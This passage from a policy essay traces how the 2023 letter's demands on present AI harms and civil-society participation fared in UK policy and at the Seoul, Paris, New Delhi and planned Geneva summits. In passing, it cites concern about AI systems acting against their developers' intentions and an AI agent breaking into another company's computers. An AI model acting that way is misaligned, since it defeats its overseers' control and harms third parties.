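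The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who was alarmed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. Kyle (2025) defended himself ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on checking AI products. Neither the challenge nor the work on checking products gives a person with a grievance any new legal right.

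Some work on present harms continued. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes manipulation and the effects of widespread AI use among its six areas of risk. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* describes research on fraud and on people's emotional dependence on chatbots, and an interest in the labour market and the spread of information. The institute therefore kept disinformation among its subjects but dropped bias. This is the clearest British case of a present harm losing priority, but the government favoured crime and national security rather than extinction risk. Several of the favoured subjects, such as fraud and child sexual abuse images, were themselves present harms.

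The other test is legislation. In April 2024 the TUC published a draft bill on AI at work, which was far more specific than the letter. It would have required employers to assess the risks and consult workers before using AI for important decisions such as hiring and dismissal. It would also have let workers ask for an explanation of a decision and for a human to reconsider it, and restricted the use of software meant to detect emotions. With the bill, the TUC answered the criticism that the signatories had no concrete proposals, but Sunak's government did not take it up.

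Campaigners were still asking for a law in November 2026, when ten people from rights groups, charities and a Cambridge research centre wrote to Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, about the government's "continued failure" to regulate AI on the basis of human rights. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) sets out their demands: binding duties on those who develop and use AI, a ban on systems incompatible with human rights, an independent regulator and ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, all without exemptions that would weaken protection. They also complained that ministers had missed a 14 November deadline to answer Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Open Rights Group and Privacy International had also been behind the 2023 letter. The TUC was not among the new signatories.

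This gap predates Bletchley. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces British policy back to 2016, when a Commons committee worried about biased AI and recommended more study before regulation. In 2018 a Lords committee thought that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence and that existing rules were enough. In 2022 ministers asked regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures, and to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones. Politicians had spent years discussing the harms the signatories cared about, with little talk of extinction to distract them, and had still not passed a general AI law.

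The focus on frontier risk did not lead to a law either. Sunak called his refusal to rush into regulation "a point of principle". Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but Ritchie and colleagues found that a year after the election Labour had not delivered them, possibly because it feared losing American investment. The researchers had their own reason to be disappointed, since they work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which takes extreme risks seriously.

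Frontier risk did get money and the prime minister's time. The government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and no comparable body appeared for algorithmic management or biased lending. But the money was not simply diverted from present harms, since ministers had first announced it to build up British AI capability and encourage its use, and only later turned the taskforce towards safety. A general reluctance to regulate explains the lack of laws better than distraction does, though distraction more plausibly explains where officials' effort went.

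That reluctance may now be weakening faster for future risks than for present harms. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that ministers had added a clause to a cyber-security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems. On 30 November, Burnham told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was still struggling to agree which risks its rules should address. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government also planned to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. If Parliament grants the inspection powers but the human rights committee's proposals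 make no progress, the signatories' criticism will be more accurate for 2026 than it was for 2023.

### Does fixing present harms prepare for future ones?

Some of the same work addresses both present harms and future risks. *Mind the Gap!* points out that people who want to explain an unfair decision and people who fear a deceptive system both need to know what goes on inside a model. Both also need ways for humans to supervise systems too complex to check by hand. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) suggests that researchers treat biased algorithms and loss of control as points on one scale of declining human agency. A driver fired by software, with no manager able to explain or reverse the decision, already experiences loss of control on a small scale. Price added that early choices about a technology can limit later ones, so a country that waits for the extreme risks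 may have no options left.

Martin disagreed. He thought that disruption to jobs, disinformation and control of military AI needed completely different responses, and that there was "no single such thing as AI safety". He was right about particular remedies. Removing postcodes from a credit model does not stop someone designing a pathogen, and a laboratory test for bioweapons knowledge does not help a dismissed driver get a hearing.

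Swoboda and colleagues examined a stronger version of the signatories' idea, that fixing ordinary human failings such as carelessness and weak regulation would make special work on superintelligence largely unnecessary. They agreed that these fixes would prevent many serious harms, but argued that a government might have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They added that humanity might get only one chance to deal with a superintelligent system, whereas regulators usually learn from accidents. The signatories claimed only to be laying foundations, which is easier to defend.

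The claim is most convincing when applied to legal powers. Martin himself wanted developers to make systems secure from the start and to be liable when they did not. A court could apply that rule to a lender's biased model today, and to the developer of an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers.

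## What became of the letter's demands at the later summits?

The signatories wanted the people affected by AI to have a powerful say at the summits, and they wanted the agenda to cover present harms. Over the next three summits the guest lists grew and the agendas widened, but civil society gained little control over what governments and companies agreed.

### Seoul

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to safety as its official themes. But *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Seoul summit brought together the same governments as Bletchley in much the same format, with a day for ministers and a separate online meeting for a smaller group of leaders.

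The main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary. Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, agreed that by the Paris summit they would present plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Velasco and colleagues count this among the summ​its' best achievements because it turned a general discussion at Bletchley into a promise with a deadline. It was also the first such agreement to include companies from so many regions.

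For the letter's supporters, the commitments had a familiar weakness: companies would write their own plans, and no law would make them follow through. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that civil society groups and technology experts at Seoul welcomed the growth of safety research but worried that narrow corporate interests dominated the field. They wanted the commitments to be mandatory, and they wanted evaluators to study how AI systems affect people and institutions in real use. A laboratory test can measure how accurately a recruitment model scores applications, for example, but not whether busy managers overrule it. The groups and experts also asked for wider participation by the public, workers and others affected by AI, which had been the letter's main demand half a year earlier.

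### Paris

France did far more to meet that demand in February 2025. More than 1,000 people took part, and the organisers divided the programme into five workstreams on public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The workstream on the future of work was a clear gain for the unions, because Bletchley had not focused on the labour market. The French also held a public consultation before the event and set up working groups and a steering committee with members from outside government.

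*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the committee and working groups as varying in their impact, and notes that the organisers restricted access to the main summit. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which had signed the 2023 letter, told Computer Weekly that the French had done "a good job of broadening the tent", and that people at the fringe events had spoken unusually frankly about the market power of a few companies. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, hoped that Paris had set "the floor and not the ceiling" for civil society participation.

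The final declaration was much closer to the letter than the Bletchley declaration had been, and it covered several concerns of the letter's signatories. The governments that signed the declaration wanted AI to be open, inclusive and ethical and to affect jobs "positively", and they wanted to avoid concentrated markets. But the US refused to sign, and so did the UK, which had started the series of summits. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said only that the government would sign initiatives in the national interest.

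The speeches also conflicted with the declaration. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape. Soon afterwards the Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive, which was meant to help people obtain redress when AI systems infringed their rights. It could have helped someone whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a loan, for example. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Computer Weekly that other legal routes remained but that the decision worried her.

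Amnesty International, another of the letter's signatories, thought France had failed on participation too. As the summit opened, it called the role of civil society and human rights activists in the main programme "wholly inadequate" (Amnesty International, 2025). Damini Satija, its director for technology and human rights, complained that the organisers had not helped activists who needed visas. Without that help, people from poorer countries may be unable to attend even if invited, and Satija took its absence as a sign that France was not committed to an equal dialogue. Satija also wanted regulation without exemptions for the police, border forces or security services, and a right for people to have decisions made with AI explained to them.

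In a statement Anthropic published on 11 February, its head, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the signatories' phrase for Bletchley. His reason was the opposite of theirs, because he thought Paris had paid too little attention to extreme risks. He expected AI systems to be comparable to a new country full of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks such as biological weapons and systems that act against their developers' intentions, and on economic disruption.

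The two critics agreed on some points. Amodei wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators test for the most serious dangers, which goes beyond the voluntary promises made at Seoul. He also warned that AI could cause the largest change to the global labour market in history, and wanted governments to measure that change and eventually make sure that everyone shared in the gains. But Amodei wanted the summit to cover different subjects, while Amnesty mainly wanted different people to attend, and France could have met either demand without meeting the other.

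Others were disappointed for different reasons. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was vague and unambitious. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from existential threats, but they too used "missed opportunity" in their title. An expert interviewed by Euronews (2025) thought the delegates should have talked more about fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and about access to computing power.

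### New Delhi

India's summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first that people could attend without an invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants. That is attendance at a week-long public event, so it is not really comparable with the 150 or so delegates at the Bletchley conference.

The Indian government also involved outsiders before the summit through working groups, expert advisory groups and accredited events, according to Hickok and colleagues. During the summit week, civil society organisations ran sessions within the main programme. The writers' own side event brought together more than 400 people from universities, campaign groups, companies and governments. Hickok and colleagues thought that researchers and campaigners from Africa, Asia and Latin America had more ways to take part than before.

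The organisers did not let civil society in on the day that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to an audience that included heads of state and technology executives. Alondra Nelson, who once directed the White House's science and technology office, pointed out that the most open event in the series had shut these groups out just when the most powerful people were there. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. She also noted that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

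Hickok and colleagues concluded that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They call the result a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups get more and more invitations to speak on panels but still have almost no part in setting the agenda or making decisions. Because the host grants access, it can also withdraw it, as India did for a day.

More than 90 countries, including the US and China, signed the New Delhi declaration. It was about giving more countries access to AI and the computing power behind it, supporting local innovation and protecting "sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. These are serious concerns for countries that would otherwise have to rent AI and computing power from a few American or Chinese companies, and the letter had said nothing specific about them. But Hickok and colleagues found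 that the declaration did not deal adequately with human rights and created no way to check whether governments kept their voluntary promises. Alanoca and Okolo thought that the Paris and New Delhi summits had both turned away from safety and governance towards innovation and promoting national companies.

The signatories had objected to the prominence of existential risk, and by 2026 the summits gave it much less attention. But that attention shifted largely to investment and national prestige, not to people fired or wrongly profiled by software.

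### Tennison's reassessment

Jeni Tennison, whose group Connected by Data had helped to coordinate the letter, wrote in the Deccan Herald after the New Delhi summit that Bletchley was, in retrospect, "the closest we have come" to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies. She thought it had also done the most to bring AI's advocates face to face with their critics. Tennison recalled the letter and its examples of present harm, and said that Bletchley had felt disconnected from public concerns at the time. She still called it "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", with few civil society guests, but she could see their influence in the chair's summary.

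Tennison's account of New Delhi is scathing. The authorities closed roads for dignitaries while ordinary delegates struggled through the traffic. Organisers brought in students to raise the attendance figures and added women to panels at the last minute. On the main day, most attendees could not get into the programme, which had no time for dialogue or dissent. Roadside banners said that AI stood for "All Inclusive". She thought the summit's real purpose was to increase the use of AI and present India as a good place to invest.

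She was less critical of Paris, where she saw a genuine attempt to gather views from around the world before attracting investment became the priority. Her example was Current AI, a foundation launched at the summit to support AI in the public interest. Governments and philanthropists had promised it €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. Tennison calculated that the annual amount was less than 0.05% of the more than $200 billion invested in AI in 2025. She found the better discussions at side events in both Paris and New Delhi, though Connected by Data had helped to organise one of those events.

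Tennison still supported the letter's demands. She argued that people should be able to refuse AI, for instance at work or when it would record a conversation with their doctor. She appealed partly to dignity and rights, but she also gave governments that care mainly about growth a practical reason: people who feel they have no control over a technology will distrust and avoid it.

Tennison's verdict on Bletchley is credible partly because it was awkward for her to give, but it is a little generous, since the testing agreement there was only voluntary. She also does not mention Seoul, which arguably came closer to concrete commitments because companies there made more detailed promises and accepted a deadline.

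Even so, a large, open event can give outsiders less influence than a small one. At Bletchley, a campaigner could sit at a roundtable with ministers and executives, object to a company's safety policy and find the objection in the chair's published account. In New Delhi, a campaigner could attend sessions all week without meeting anyone who had worked on the declaration. As an event grows, the leaders tend to withdraw into a smaller meeting inside it, and outsiders' influence then depends on being invited to that meeting.

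Bletchley's small format, however, helped only the people the government had invited, and it had invited no unions, whose members could at least have registered for New Delhi. Between the two summits, governments had also become keener to compete for investment and the US had turned against regulation, so a roundtable of 150 people in 2026 might have achieved no more than the much larger New Delhi summit did. Controlling the guest list does not guarantee a balanced discussion either. *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) made the same complaint about an invitation-only summit in Dublin that October, outside the series, where companies and business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots and the one trade unionist was a late addition.

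### Rival plans for the series

The summits have no treaty or permanent office, so each host chooses the guests and the agenda. Almost everyone who has written about reforming the series wants more continuity, but they disagree about who should make the decisions.

A week before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues made the fullest case for a small core group. Their paper has 30 authors, most from universities and research institutes and two from Google DeepMind, and not all of them endorsed every recommendation. They argued that no other international forum concentrates on the most capable AI systems, and that the summits should keep that role. They also thought a very large meeting tends to produce weak agreements, because the text has to satisfy everyone.

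They therefore proposed two tracks. The first would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and governments would qualify by criteria such as their country's technical ability or their legal authority over leading developers. They suggested 15 countries, including China, India and the US, plus the European Union. Leading AI companies would also join, perhaps as observers. The second track would deal with AI in the public interest and involve a wider range of countries and voices. A committee drawn from the first track would run the summit series, and a small permanent staff would keep records from one summit to the next. Past, present and future hosts would plan together.

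The strongest argument for this plan is that only the companies can carry out a promise to test their models, and only a few governments have any authority over those companies. The commitments made at Seoul came from a similar format. But the plan reserves places in the core group for companies and not for unions or campaigners, who would presumably be limited to the second track. That would make permanent the arrangement the signatories objected to. The paper acknowledges that a select group could look elitist and lose legitimacy, and offers the second track as a possible remedy.

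Hickok and colleagues wanted "mingled tracks" instead, where governments, companies and civil society would deliberate together. Their article appeared on the website of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. They wanted the people most affected by AI to have "an equal seat at the table", the words the signatories had used in 2023, and "an opportunity to write the recipe". The second phrase makes the demand clearer than the letter did, because writing the recipe means helping to decide what governments discuss and sign.

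Alanoca and Okolo, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also wanted civil society to help design the agenda. They asked for open discussions, dates that suit people from different regions, and help with the cost of visiting Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities.

Neither article explains who would choose the civil society representatives. The choice would make a big difference, because groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Amnesty International would take an agenda in different directions. Governments may also be less willing to negotiate frankly in front of campaigners. However, there is a precedent in Geneva itself at the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency where representatives of workers and employers vote alongside governments on international labour standards. Unions have had formal power there for more than a century,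 though on a narrower range of subjects than an AI summit covers.

### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland began asking for advice early. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) describes clear frustration with summits that produce principles but do not put them into practice. It drew on an invitation-only roundtable, which two Swiss officials helped moderate, and an open call for written contributions. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* reports 55 submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers.

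In May, the Swiss communications office co-hosted an online workshop with more than 65 participants from five regions. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) records officials saying they wanted people and companies from the Global South to be heard and were considering how to give the summit series a more permanent form. Participants asked for travel funding, help with visas and a formal role for civil society in setting the agenda. They also wanted a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timetable for each. They thought biometric surveillance, one of the harms in the 2023 letter, was among the subjects that should have priority alongside longer-term frontier risks.

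Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" to reflect inclusivity and neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). On 6 July the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, announced the dates, 21 and 22 June 2027. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Rösti said Switzerland would emphasise participation by everyone, including developing countries. Speaking for a coalition of about 40 governments, he also called for AI governance that genuinely involves groups outside government, although he was referring to international processes in general.

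The government gave more detail in August. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists civil society among the participants, alongside governments, international organisations, academia and business. It also announces a "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations before the summit that are open to campaigners and researchers as well as governments and companies. The theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", is broad enough to cover both frontier risks and present harms. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations.

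The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on the official agenda or political outcomes. That partly addresses the old complaint about corporate power, though companies can have influence without being sponsors. In September, Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that Rösti was confident of success despite the fairly small budget. In the August announcements, the government did not mention paying for campaigners' travel, or specify who would be admitted to the leaders' sessions or whether civil society would help write the agenda.
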